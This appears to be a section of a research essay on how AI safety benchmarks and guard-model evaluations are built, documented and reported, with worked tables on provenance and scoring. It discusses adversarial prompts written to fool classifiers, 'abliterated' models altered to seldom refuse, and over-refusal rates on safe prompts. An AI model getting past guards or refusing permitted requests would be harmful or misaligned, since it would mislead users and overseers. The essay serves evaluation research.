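A merged dataset can also receive the same prompt from more than one source. Of the 9,491 prompts, 3,099 came from the training set of the first AEGIS dataset, which had taken them from a collection released by Anthropic. GuardEval includes both WildGuard and AEGIS2.0, the successor to that dataset, so it could contain some of these prompts twice. Machlovi and colleagues describe how they handled labels and sampling in the merger but don't mention removing duplicates.

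The combined dataset reduces all labels to "safe" and "unsafe", and its paper acknowledges that people did not reread the texts to do this. The meaning of "unsafe" therefore varies by component. In the paper's sample of prompts, a CoCoNot request for a detailed plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal is labelled unsafe. CoCoNot covers requests that a chatbot shouldn't simply fulfil for many reasons, including danger and missing information. Two prompts from Nemo-Safety share the subcategory "Needs Caution", but one is labelled safe and the other unsafe.

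The table of components also shows that GuardEval's "106 fine-grained categories" is the sum of the category counts for its 13 datasets, so a category that occurs in two of them counts twice. HateBase supplies 49 of the 106, and MetaHate supplies two, hate and not hate. The response counts in the table add up to 61,969, but the stated total is 64,484, which leaves 2,515 responses without a listed source.

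A dataset's origin affects how to read the results. Machlovi and colleagues trained their own guard, GGuard, on GuardEval and compared it with others on a GuardEval test set of about 6,700 items. GGuard's macro-averaged F1 for prompts was 0.832, compared with 0.614 for Llama Guard and 0.278 for WildGuard. On WildGuard's own test data, WildGuard came first, with 0.889 to GGuard's 0.860, so GGuard and WildGuard each beat the other on the collection they had trained on.

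WildGuard's 0.278 is oddly low. If half the prompts were harmful, a guard that gave every prompt the same label would score 0.33. The cause could be conflicting label standards or an error in reading the guard's output. Results for each component would help distinguish these explanations, but the published component sizes cover the whole collection rather than the test set.

GGuard also did well on average across five outside benchmarks, including OLID and TweetEval. Both are collections of tweets, and TweetEval's offensive-language task reuses OLID. MetaHate was built from similar datasets. Before treating OLID and TweetEval as unseen, a reader would have to compare them with every dataset in MetaHate and HateBase.

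*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* merges datasets more carefully to build GuardZoo. Several language models relabelled every item under one set of categories, and people settled the disputed cases. Relabelling resolves the conflict between definitions, but it doesn't remove the overlap with other benchmarks. Four of GuardZoo's nine sources are also in GuardEval, and they supply 79% of its items, so a guard's results on the two benchmarks are not independent. Kang and colleagues say that GuardBench, another merged benchmark, inherits the limitations of its components.

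### Four ways to document a dataset

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for documentation. Four of them are particularly relevant to benchmarks:

| Format | Form | Coverage of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets (2018, revised 2021) | Written answers to several dozen questions | Collection methods and dates, sampling, cleaning, labelling, reliance on outside material |
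| Data Statements for NLP (2018, later revised) | Short written sections | Reasons for choosing the texts, their writers and labellers, the setting in which people wrote them |
| Croissant (2024) | A file that software can read | Basic fields for files and licences, plus optional responsible-AI fields for collection, cleaning and labelling |
| BetterBench (2024) | A checklist of 46 practices for benchmarks | Mainly whether the makers documented how they obtained the test items |

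Gebru and colleagues' datasheets are the most thorough format for documenting a newly collected dataset. Bender and Friedman's Data Statements have the most useful rule for merged datasets, which is that anyone who builds a dataset from older ones should attach the statements for those datasets. If Machlovi and colleagues had been able to attach statements for all 13 component datasets, the mistake about WildGuard's labels would have been much easier to spot.

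Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes it practical to search thousands of datasets at once. Its responsible-AI fields include collection dates, labelling tools and the number of labels per item. A website can generate the basic fields automatically from the uploaded files, but somebody has to write the responsible-AI fields, so a valid Croissant file may contain almost nothing about sources.

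BetterBench is the only one of the four designed specifically for benchmarks. It covers a benchmark from design to retirement, so relatively little of it concerns where the examples came from. All four formats leave room to name an adversary model or count the texts that a filter rejected, but none has a standard field for either. Someone could complete any of them and still omit the facts needed to interpret an adversarial benchmark.

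The evidence on whether people fill in such forms is mixed. In 2024, Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI datasets. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. However, a section that has text can still omit the search terms.

Bean and colleagues offer a shorter checklist for reused data. They recommend that makers state whether they adapted an older dataset, discuss its strengths and weaknesses, explain their changes, and compare models' performance on the old and new versions. The comparison is especially useful for catching unreported changes. If a guard's score jumps by 20 points after a merger that supposedly changed only the label names, something else probably changed too.

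### Two audits of published benchmarks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) explicitly state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues wrote "uncover" here, evidently meaning "do not cover". Only 79 (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. The other benchmarks may still have sensible definitions, but readers have less to compare them with. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends because people classified the benchmarks by hand.

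Without a list of what a benchmark leaves out, its score looks broader than it is. For example, *KZ-SafetyPrompts* and *RAG-Safety-Bench* both cover "safety", but they include quite different kinds of harm because of the sources they draw on. A reader who knows what is missing from one benchmark can look for another that covers it.

In Bean and colleagues' broader review of 445 benchmarks, 8.1% were about alignment and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. The rate of reuse is probably higher across the field, because they excluded benchmarks that merely repackaged older ones.

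They also looked for convenience sampling, in which makers use whatever data is easiest to get. In their recommendations, they say that 27.0% of benchmarks do this. In their results, however, they report that 12.3% rely on it entirely and "another 27.0%" use it in part, for a total of 39.3%. Whichever figure is right, it is a large minority in a set of papers from leading conferences.

The low share that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, 16%, is a separate problem, but poor records make it worse. Most simple tests treat items as independent. If half of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts are light rewrites of the other half, it has closer to 500 independent items, and a researcher can't adjust for that without knowing which prompts are related.

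Bean and colleagues' percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Neither audit directly measured how completely dataset makers had recorded their sources.

### Revising and retiring benchmarks

A record also has to cover what happens after publication. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed AI safety benchmarks. One regularly updated a benchmark, while the other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

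Developers who did not update their benchmarks gave practical reasons. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive because they never learned whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data on mental health, which was hard to obtain. The developer who did make updates assumed that public prompts would soon enter models' training data, and estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset.

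Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues also found participants through their own contacts and social media, which they say limits the results. But the interviews give plausible reasons for a problem seen elsewhere: researchers still test on Waseem and Hovy's tweets a decade after their publication.

Li and colleagues point out that the field has no established norms for revising or retiring a benchmark. Benchmark makers could number their versions and announce when they will stop supporting an old one, as software developers do. With a version number and a list of changes, readers could at least check whether two papers had used the same texts. The maker could also state in advance what would trigger a revision, such as most guards scoring above 95% or the discovery that 5% of the labels are wrong.

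### A model record

Suppose a company builds a benchmark of 2,500 comments to test classifiers that detect harassment on a gaming forum. It uses five sources. The first part of the record shows what the company collected:

| Source | Comments | Harmful | Dates | Query or instructions | Generator or adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, random | 1,000 | 2% | January–March 2026 | Random sample of public comments | None |
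| Forum, search | 500 | 40% | January–March 2026 | 30 search terms, all listed | None |
| Hired writers | 300 | 50% | April 2026 | Instructions attached, 12 writers | Adversary: classifier X, version 2.1 |
| Language model | 400 | 95% | May 2026 | Prompt attached | Generator: model Y, with version and access date |
| Older dataset | 300 | 90% | Written 2017–2018, copied May 2026 | Original makers' search for slurs | None |

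The second part shows what the company did with the comments:

| Source | Filter | Rejected | Labels and agreement (alpha) | Edits and known overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, random | Removed other languages | 40 | Three people, 0.71 | Names removed |
| Forum, search | Removed near-duplicates | 130 | Three people, 0.58 | Names removed; 25 of the rejected comments were in the random sample |
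| Hired writers | Kept only comments that fooled X | 900 | Three people, 0.49 | 60 are edited versions of other comments |
| Language model | A second model removed comments it judged safe | 200 | From the prompt; people checked 50 and disagreed with 9 | None known |
| Older dataset | Removed very long posts | 100 | Original labels, with "offensive" counted as harmful; agreement unknown | In the public training data of guard Z |

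Several problems are visible before anyone runs a classifier.

The *harmful shares* show that source is confounded with harmfulness. A rule based only on the source would label the first two groups safe and the last two harmful, and would get half of the writers' comments right. It would give 980 + 300 + 150 + 380 + 270 = 2,080 correct answers, or 83%, compared with 59% for labeling everything safe.

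The *dates* show that some posts are from 2017, so their slang may be out of date and most language models could have been trained on them. Readers can compare the dates of the newer comments with a model's training cutoff to check whether it could have been trained on those too.

The *search terms and instructions* help readers find topic bias and missing types of harm. If 20 of 30 search terms are slurs, the search will have found little implicit abuse. If the writers' instructions mention only insults, the benchmark probably doesn't test for threats.

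Naming the *generator* lets others check whether it repeats certain phrases and whether related models do unusually well on its comments. The version matters because one product name can cover several models over a year. The *adversary* also matters, because classifier X will score zero on all 300 of the writers' comments and should not be ranked on a dataset that includes those comments.

The filters and rejected items show what else the benchmark might have contained. The writers produced 1,200 comments to get 300 that fooled X, a success rate of 25%. Without the 900 rejected comments, a reader would know that X can be fooled but not how often the attempts failed. The filter on the generated comments may have removed the most subtle harassment, because it kept only comments that a second model recognised as harmful.

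*Labels and agreement* suggest where the benchmark's own answers are doubtful. People who checked 50 of the generated comments disagreed with the labels on nine, or 18%. At that rate, about 72 of the 400 would be mislabeled, although the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. The low agreement on the writers' comments could mean that the comments are subtle or that they are ambiguous.

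Finally, the *edits and overlaps* show that 60 comments are not independent of the others and that guard Z may have memorised the older dataset. The company could report guard Z's results without the 300 overlapping comments.

A table like this is enough for readers, but anyone merging the dataset with another one also needs a code for each comment's source, the comment's identifier in any older dataset, and its original label. The codes also let researchers check for confounding by training a classifier to recognise the sources.

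### Objections to keeping and publishing records

The most common practical objection is that keeping track of search terms and rejected items takes time, and the developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed already lacked the resources for updates. But most of the information in the model record already exists while a benchmark is being built, so saving it then takes little work. Reconstructing it years later can be impossible. A merger like GuardEval requires more work, because its makers would have to investigate dozens of older datasets. They could reasonably mark some fields "unknown", which is still better than entering "Human" for labels that came from GPT-4.

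Privacy is harder to protect, because anyone can search for the exact words of a public post and often find its author, even after the dataset's maker has removed the name. Waseem and Hovy's method of publishing only tweet identifiers helps, because a tweet that its author deletes also drops out of later copies of the dataset. The data loss that hampered *LAHM* was partly due to people deleting their own posts.

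Removing all information about authors would make author bias impossible to detect. Instead, a dataset's maker can replace each name with a random code and publish the number of comments per code. That would have been enough to show that one account had posted nearly all the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. For sensitive subjects such as self-harm, even the codes may reveal too much, and the maker could publish only a summary, such as the share of comments from the ten most active authors.

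Published items can also leak into training data. One of Li and colleagues' participants believed that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone. That seems too pessimistic, since a model may see a prompt in training without learning the desired response, but leakage is still a risk. However, a provenance record doesn't have to include the test items. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back a set of items for later, uncontaminated tests, and the record can describe that set in full.

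A record of a dataset's origins can reveal too much even if it contains no test items. A developer could use the published search terms or generation prompt to collect or generate thousands of similar texts and train a guard on them. The guard's benchmark score would rise, but it might not get better at detecting other kinds of harm. Instructions for generating dangerous requests could also help people misuse a chatbot, so benchmark makers can show the exact wording only to independent reviewers, as they can with dangerous adversarial prompts. Publishing ordinary search terms usually seems worth the risk because it lets anyone check for topic bias.

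Secret test sets are the hardest case, because outsiders can't compare the record with the texts. MLCommons has tried a compromise with AILuminate, a benchmark that tests chatbots' responses to hazardous prompts. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps half of them secret for official tests and uses the other half for practice. Anyone can download 1,200 of the practice prompts.

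The public sample lets outsiders judge the style of the prompts and look for mistakes. If reviewers found 24 faulty prompts among the 1,200, they could estimate that 2% of all the prompts were faulty, or about 240 of the 12,000 secret ones, with a range of roughly 160 to 360 to allow for sampling error. That estimate would be valid only if the published prompts were a random sample and the secret ones had the same writers, instructions and checks. A source table for each set would let readers compare the two without revealing any secret prompts.

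Independent reviewers would still have to confirm that the table was accurate. This matters more for AILuminate than for most benchmarks, because some members of MLCommons develop the kind of models that AILuminate tests. Reviewers with access to the secret half could check a random sample of prompts against the table and publish the number of errors. MLCommons could also release each set of secret prompts after replacing it. Everyone could then check the old scores, but only after companies had used those scores.

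## Reporting a benchmark score

Documenting a dataset's sources helps readers interpret scores on it. The same score can be used to support a narrow or broad claim, but a broad claim needs much more evidence.

### Three claims

A published score usually stands for one of three claims:

1. The model did this well on these items.
2. The model would do about as well on new items from the same sources.
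3. The model is safe enough for a particular use.

To support a claim about a model's score on a particular set of prompts, a publisher needs correct labels and has to name the exact versions of the model, the dataset and the scorer. If a guard model classifies 83 of 100 prompts correctly and always gives the same answers, its score on those prompts is exactly 83%. A chatbot's replies vary from run to run, so several runs give a better estimate of its average score.

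A score needs a confidence interval when it is used to estimate how a model would perform on similar prompts, because another 100 prompts from the same sources would give a slightly different score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, gives an interval of 74% to 89% for 83 correct answers out of 100. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the benchmark's own prompts "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar prompts "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

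ISED also warns that a model with 87 correct answers may be no better than one with 83, since their intervals overlap. That is right for 100 questions. Even if the higher-scoring model gets everything right that the other does, plus four more, there is a 12.5% chance that equally good models would split four questions so unevenly. However, overlap is a crude test when both models answer the same questions. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals still overlap slightly (80.5–85.2% and 84.8–88.9%). But if exactly one model is right on 100 of those questions, and the higher-scoring model is right on 70 of them, the chance of such an uneven split between equally good models is below 1 in 10,000.

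A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts were sampled from each source. To make claims about a new source, a publisher needs results on a source excluded from training, as in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation.

The third claim requires test texts that resemble those the model will process in use. The publisher must also estimate how common harmful content is and decide which errors are tolerable. The system tested must be the one people use, which outsiders can seldom confirm. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough to fully connect a safety evaluation to the system being served, which may have different filters, instructions or updates.

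### Swapping prompts and scorers

When a benchmark tests a chatbot's replies, its score depends on the scorer as well as the prompts. To separate these effects, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took the prompt sets and scorers from five benchmarks. They judged the replies to each prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations.

They did this for 13 open models. Four were ordinary chatbots, three were "abliterated" versions (altered so they seldom refuse), and six were versions that other people had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers read the same reply, so any difference between their scores on one prompt set comes from the scorers.

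| Benchmark | Judge model | What the scorer looks for | Average with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.568 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Degree of compliance with a request that breaks policy | 2.508 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 0.201 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer instead of a refusal | 0.211 |
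| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 0.974 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97.4% of the replies to the benchmark's own prompts unsafe. On the same replies, the unsafe rate was about 45% with the StrongREJECT scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave very high rates on the other prompt sets, so the main cause of the 97.4% rate was the scorer, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, including a harmless one.

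Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how much a model's unsafe rate varied with the scorer and with the prompts. They changed the scorer while keeping the prompt set fixed, then changed the prompts while keeping the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for changes of scorer and 0.099 for changes of prompts. Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 models, and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05). They call the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because their sample was small.

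They excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer from analyses that required distinguishing between models. They apparently excluded it here too, because the spreads they report for individual prompt sets are too small to include it. If so, 0.155 is the effect of switching between four reasonably sensible scorers, and switching to a bad one would have a larger effect.

The choice of prompts and scorer also affected the ranking of the models, mostly in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. A model trained for finance moved by nine places depending on the combination of prompts and scorer, and two others, one medical and one financial, moved by six. Some movement is expected because models with similar unsafe rates swap places easily. It still matters because buyers are most likely to need help choosing between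 similar models, and a developer free to use any combination can choose one that makes its model look safer.

### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether benchmarks that share a category name measure the same thing. For each category of harm, they calculated the average correlation between rankings of the 13 models on that category in different benchmarks, such as privacy in HarmEval and HEx-PHI. They also calculated the average correlation between that category and other categories in the same benchmark. If "privacy" means much the same across benchmarks, the first correlation should be higher.

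| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten categories passed this test, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, such small margins could easily be due to chance. The abliterated models also make the test harder to pass. They answer nearly everything, so they rank as unsafe in every category, which raises the correlation between unrelated categories.

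The gaps for the last three categories are much larger, at 0.33 or more. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as prompts about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise a response only if it gives steps that someone could follow. The prompts may also differ, because the researchers matched categories by name. A developer should therefore not describe a model as "safe on privacy" based on one benchmark.

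### Prompts that split the scorers

How a prompt set was built seems to affect how much scorers disagree about the replies. The average standard deviation across scorers was 0.107 for StrongREJECT's prompts, 0.108 for JailbreakBench's, 0.142 for HEx-PHI's and 0.197 for HarmEval's.

StrongREJECT uses prompts that call for specific, checkable answers, and JailbreakBench uses behaviours that a model can carry out in a single text. Both give a scorer something definite to look for in the reply. HarmEval instead filters prompts with the toxicity classifier Perspective API, using a threshold of 0.7. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, this selects prompts for toxic wording, whether or not it is clear what a harmful answer would contain.

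A filter like this also determines which kinds of harm the benchmark includes. Perspective API flagged only 2.7% of the toxic prompts that Lin and colleagues collected from real chatbot users, so it would probably discard most requests like those.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few prompt sets that differ in many other ways. For example, if models refuse most of the prompts in a set, scorers have little to disagree about. A direct test would split a large prompt collection in half, apply the toxicity filter to one half, select prompts that ask for specific answers from the other, and compare the scorers on both.

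A benchmark's maker could get consistent verdicts by leaving out all prompts about privacy and political campaigning, so consistency alone doesn't make a benchmark good. It would be better to keep these prompts, report their results separately and have people judge the replies.

### Why the prompts still matter

How much the prompts and the scorer each appear to matter depends on how widely the researchers vary them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell deliberately chose five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies. None of the five is a sample of ordinary chatbot traffic or forum posts. The scorers vary more, from one that flags almost any answer to one that flags only answers with specific harmful details. The figures of 0.155 and 0.099 therefore don't show that the source of the prompts is a minor matter.

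The study also measures only unsafe replies, not how often the models refuse safe prompts. Refusal rates can vary widely with the source of the prompts. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' comparison of five collections of hard safe prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 8.5% to 58.1%. The standard deviation of its five rates is at least 0.17, larger than the 0.155 for scorers. The two figures measure different things, but they are a reason not to treat "scorers matter more than prompts" as a general rule.

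Khan and Hadfield-Menell also evaluated each scorer as a whole, without separating the judge model from its instructions, examples or threshold. A developer who wants steadier scores therefore can't tell from this study which to change first.

### Scaffolds, formats and a revised result

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six chat models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and refusals. Each model answered both directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that, for example, have a model check its work or split a question into parts. The study collected 60,112 scored responses.

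Gringras found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The benchmarks differ in subject, prompts and scorer all at once, so the 15.1% is not an estimate of how much prompt sources matter and need not conflict with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results.

Both studies found that the scoring method strongly affects results. An earlier version of Gringras's paper identified refusals by looking for keywords, and the revised version uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. The two methods agreed poorly on the same 11,622 responses, with a kappa of 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement). Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the paper's five exploratory findings. For one effect, keyword scoring showed a fall of 14.2 points, while the judge showed a rise of 3.6 points.

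Even capable judges can disagree about refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with Gemini (kappa 0.86), but GPT-5.2's kappa on the refusal benchmark was only 0.49 in a much smaller check.

The format of a question can also change the score. Five of the chatbots answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, they gave an acceptable answer 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% of the time in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-ended one. Software checked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the combined effect of format and scorer.

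Only the refusal benchmark concerns harmful requests, and it shows why a single score can mislead. It has 375 safe prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that a model should answer and 125 harmful prompts from XSTest that it should refuse. When a scaffold split prompts into parts, the combined score rose by 8.4 points on average. GPT-5.2 improved on the safe prompts, with refusals falling from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4 got worse on the harmful ones, with refusals falling from 94.4% to 83.2%. If one model changed in both ways, its combined score would gain 15 points from the safe prompts and lose 2.8 from the harmful ones, rising by about 12 points even though the model refused fewer harmful requests.

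Gringras also estimated how reliably an average of the four benchmarks would measure safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first estimate was 0.000, which is probably why Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the result as "near-zero". In the October 2026 revision, the estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be almost useless or very good. This uncertainty is a sound reason not to base a decision to release a model on the average, but it doesn't show that benchmarks disagree completely.

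Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, an unusual conflict of interest that Gringras discloses. The main result about scaffolds held when Gringras left that model out.

### A reporting standard

Taken with the problems in earlier sections, these results suggest that anyone who publishes a score should report six things.

1. The results for each source, with harmful and safe examples kept apart and the number of each.
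2. The results on sources that the model did not train on.
3. The prevalence assumed for real use, and the precision that follows from it.
4. Confidence intervals.
5. The name and version of any adversary model.
6. The scorer and its version.

For a chatbot, the last item includes the judge model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would add evidence that people have checked the judge against replies from current models. For a guard, it includes the guard's instructions or policy, its threshold, and how answers that the software could not read were counted. Unreadable answers can change the score. In Gringras's study, the software could not read 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers with one scaffold. The model's safety rate was 69.8% with those answers counted as unsafe and 74.0% with them excluded.

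Suppose a company has built a guard called G and tests version 1.3 on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The announcement might read:

> Guard G has an F1 of 0.95 on our safety benchmark.

The benchmark has four sources. This table gives the results for each, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Source | Harmful prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1,584 of 1,600 (98.4–99.4%) | 12 of 1,200 (0.6–1.7%) | 0.99 |
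| Real users | 80 of 100 (71–87%) | 15 of 500 (1.8–4.9%) | 0.82 |
| Hired writers | 180 of 200 (85–93%) | 50 of 200 (20–31%) | 0.84 |
| Writers trying to fool G 1.0 | 60 of 100 (50–69%) | 30 of 100 (22–40%) | 0.63 |

In total, the guard catches 1,904 harmful prompts and flags 107 safe ones, so the F1 of 0.95 is correct. But F1 is below 0.85 on every source except the generated prompts, which make up 80% of the harmful examples. The first interval would also be too narrow if many of the generated prompts were variations on a few templates.

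The company trained the guard on other prompts from every source except the real users. It can therefore train three more versions, leaving out one source each time:

| Source | Harmful caught, source in training | Harmful caught, source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 99% | 86% |
| Hired writers | 90% | 79% |
| Writers trying to fool G 1.0 | 60% | 41% |

The company should publish the matching false-positive rates too, since a guard can catch more harmful prompts simply by flagging more of everything.

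The prompts from real users are the best guide to performance in use. If the company expects 1% of prompts to be harmful, precision is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0297), or about 21%, and F1 is about 0.34. Precision would be 33% with both rates at the favourable ends of their intervals and 13% with both at the unfavourable ends. It would be 58% if 5% of prompts were harmful, so the company should also explain where its 1% comes from.

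The announcement could then read:

> Guard G 1.3 caught 80 of 100 harmful prompts from real users (95% interval 71–87%) and wrongly flagged 15 of 500 safe ones (1.8–4.9%). At these rates, if 1% of prompts are harmful, about one flag in five will be correct. The guard had not been trained on prompts from this source. It also caught 60 of 100 harmful prompts written to get past version 1.0. Three people labelled each prompt, and we used the guard's default instructions and threshold.

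This version is less impressive, but a customer can use it to estimate how many prompts staff will have to review. It still doesn't show that the guard is safe enough, because that depends on what is in the fifth that the guard misses and what happens to a prompt after the guard flags it.

### Rules and official guidance

Current rules focus more on whether developers must evaluate their models than on what a published score should include. Khan and Hadfield-Menell criticise several frameworks for this, including the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate them using standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that such requirements leave developers to choose the prompts, scorers and thresholds behind a claim.

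The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan and the United States, describes this requirement. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions, which a developer can hardly demonstrate without knowing where the test prompts came from. The code therefore gives developers an indirect reason to keep records of their sources.

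Article 10 of the AI Act mentions the origin of test data, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It governs how developers manage their data, not what they publish about a score.

The network's guidance recommends finding out how a benchmark was constructed, reading some of its items, and checking automated scoring against human judgements. These steps are useful to anyone using an existing benchmark, but the guidance mainly covers capability tests. It excludes refusal testing, the construction of new evaluations and the interpretation of results, which are the main concerns with harmful-content benchmarks.

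In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) announced a voluntary draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. Gringras points out that neither this draft nor the AI Act requires developers to test a model in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats.

ISED's guidance comes closest to covering dataset sources. It recommends describing the kinds of questions in a dataset, their languages and writing style, and when they were created. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, evaluators should still explain how they created and checked the dataset. ISED also recommends reporting confidence intervals, the judge's instructions and version, and any conflicts of interest. Its advice covers about half of the six-part standard but leaves out separate results for each source, results on sources left out of training,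 and the name of an adversary model.

### What publishers report now

Artificial Analysis' 2026 comparison of guard models already does several of these things. It names its three datasets (WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest), publishes recall and specificity alongside F1, and lets readers view the results for each dataset. It also prints all the instructions given to the guards, which matters because some guards need a written policy and Artificial Analysis wrote those policies itself. Its policy for ShieldGemma covers more kinds of harm than the four it is advertised to detect, so a low score could partly reflect the wider task.

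The headline score is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. Equal weighting stops ToxicChat, which has 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, from dominating the result, but each F1 score still depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are harmful, and 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are. A reader might wrongly conclude that the guard is worse at judging prompts from real users.

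A third of the headline average comes from WildGuardTest, whose makers also built WildGuard, one of the guards in the comparison, so WildGuard may have an advantage. Artificial Analysis can't retrain other companies' guards to exclude a particular data source, but it could mark such connections in its results. Its text gives no confidence intervals or estimate of precision at a realistic prevalence, though it does disclose its partnership with NVIDIA. Machlovi and colleagues' GuardEval paper reports less, with no separate results for the components of its test set.

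In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single safety-testing procedure that developers of leading models apply consistently. Developers differ in the judges they use, the number of attempts they allow an attacker, and the way they present results. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to describe their tests, including the active safeguards, the test software and the effort allowed. These details help readers compare two runs of the same test, but readers also need to know where the prompts came from to judge what the test covers.

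### Will anyone read it?

One objection to a six-part standard is that few people will read the results. Someone choosing a guard may have an afternoon to compare ten products, and will probably look for one number. Researchers also already have many forms to fill in. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sets out a checklist for language model evaluations and describes several related ones, including the 32-item REFORMS.

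The objection is a good reason to write a short summary, but not to leave out the details. The longer announcement for Guard G takes under a minute to read, and the tables can go on a separate page. ISED recommends a similar layered arrangement, with a public account for most readers and more sensitive details for developers or trusted institutions.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a short display that could go above a longer report. For each score, it shows whether the model's developer, an outside group or both together reported it, and whether anyone else has reported the same score. This would help a hurried reader notice when only the developer has reported a score. A card for harmful-content benchmarks could also show what share of the examples came from the largest data source. For Guard G, that would be 80% of the harmful examples.

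A detailed report can be useful even if few people read it, because one researcher who checks the details, as Wiegand and colleagues did with Waseem and Hovy's search terms, can warn everyone else who uses the dataset. Later researchers couldn't check a short summary that left out the underlying tables.

Some people will quote a single number even when the publisher provides more. For a guard, recall on prompts from real users is a better choice than pooled F1, as long as the false-positive rate appears beside it.
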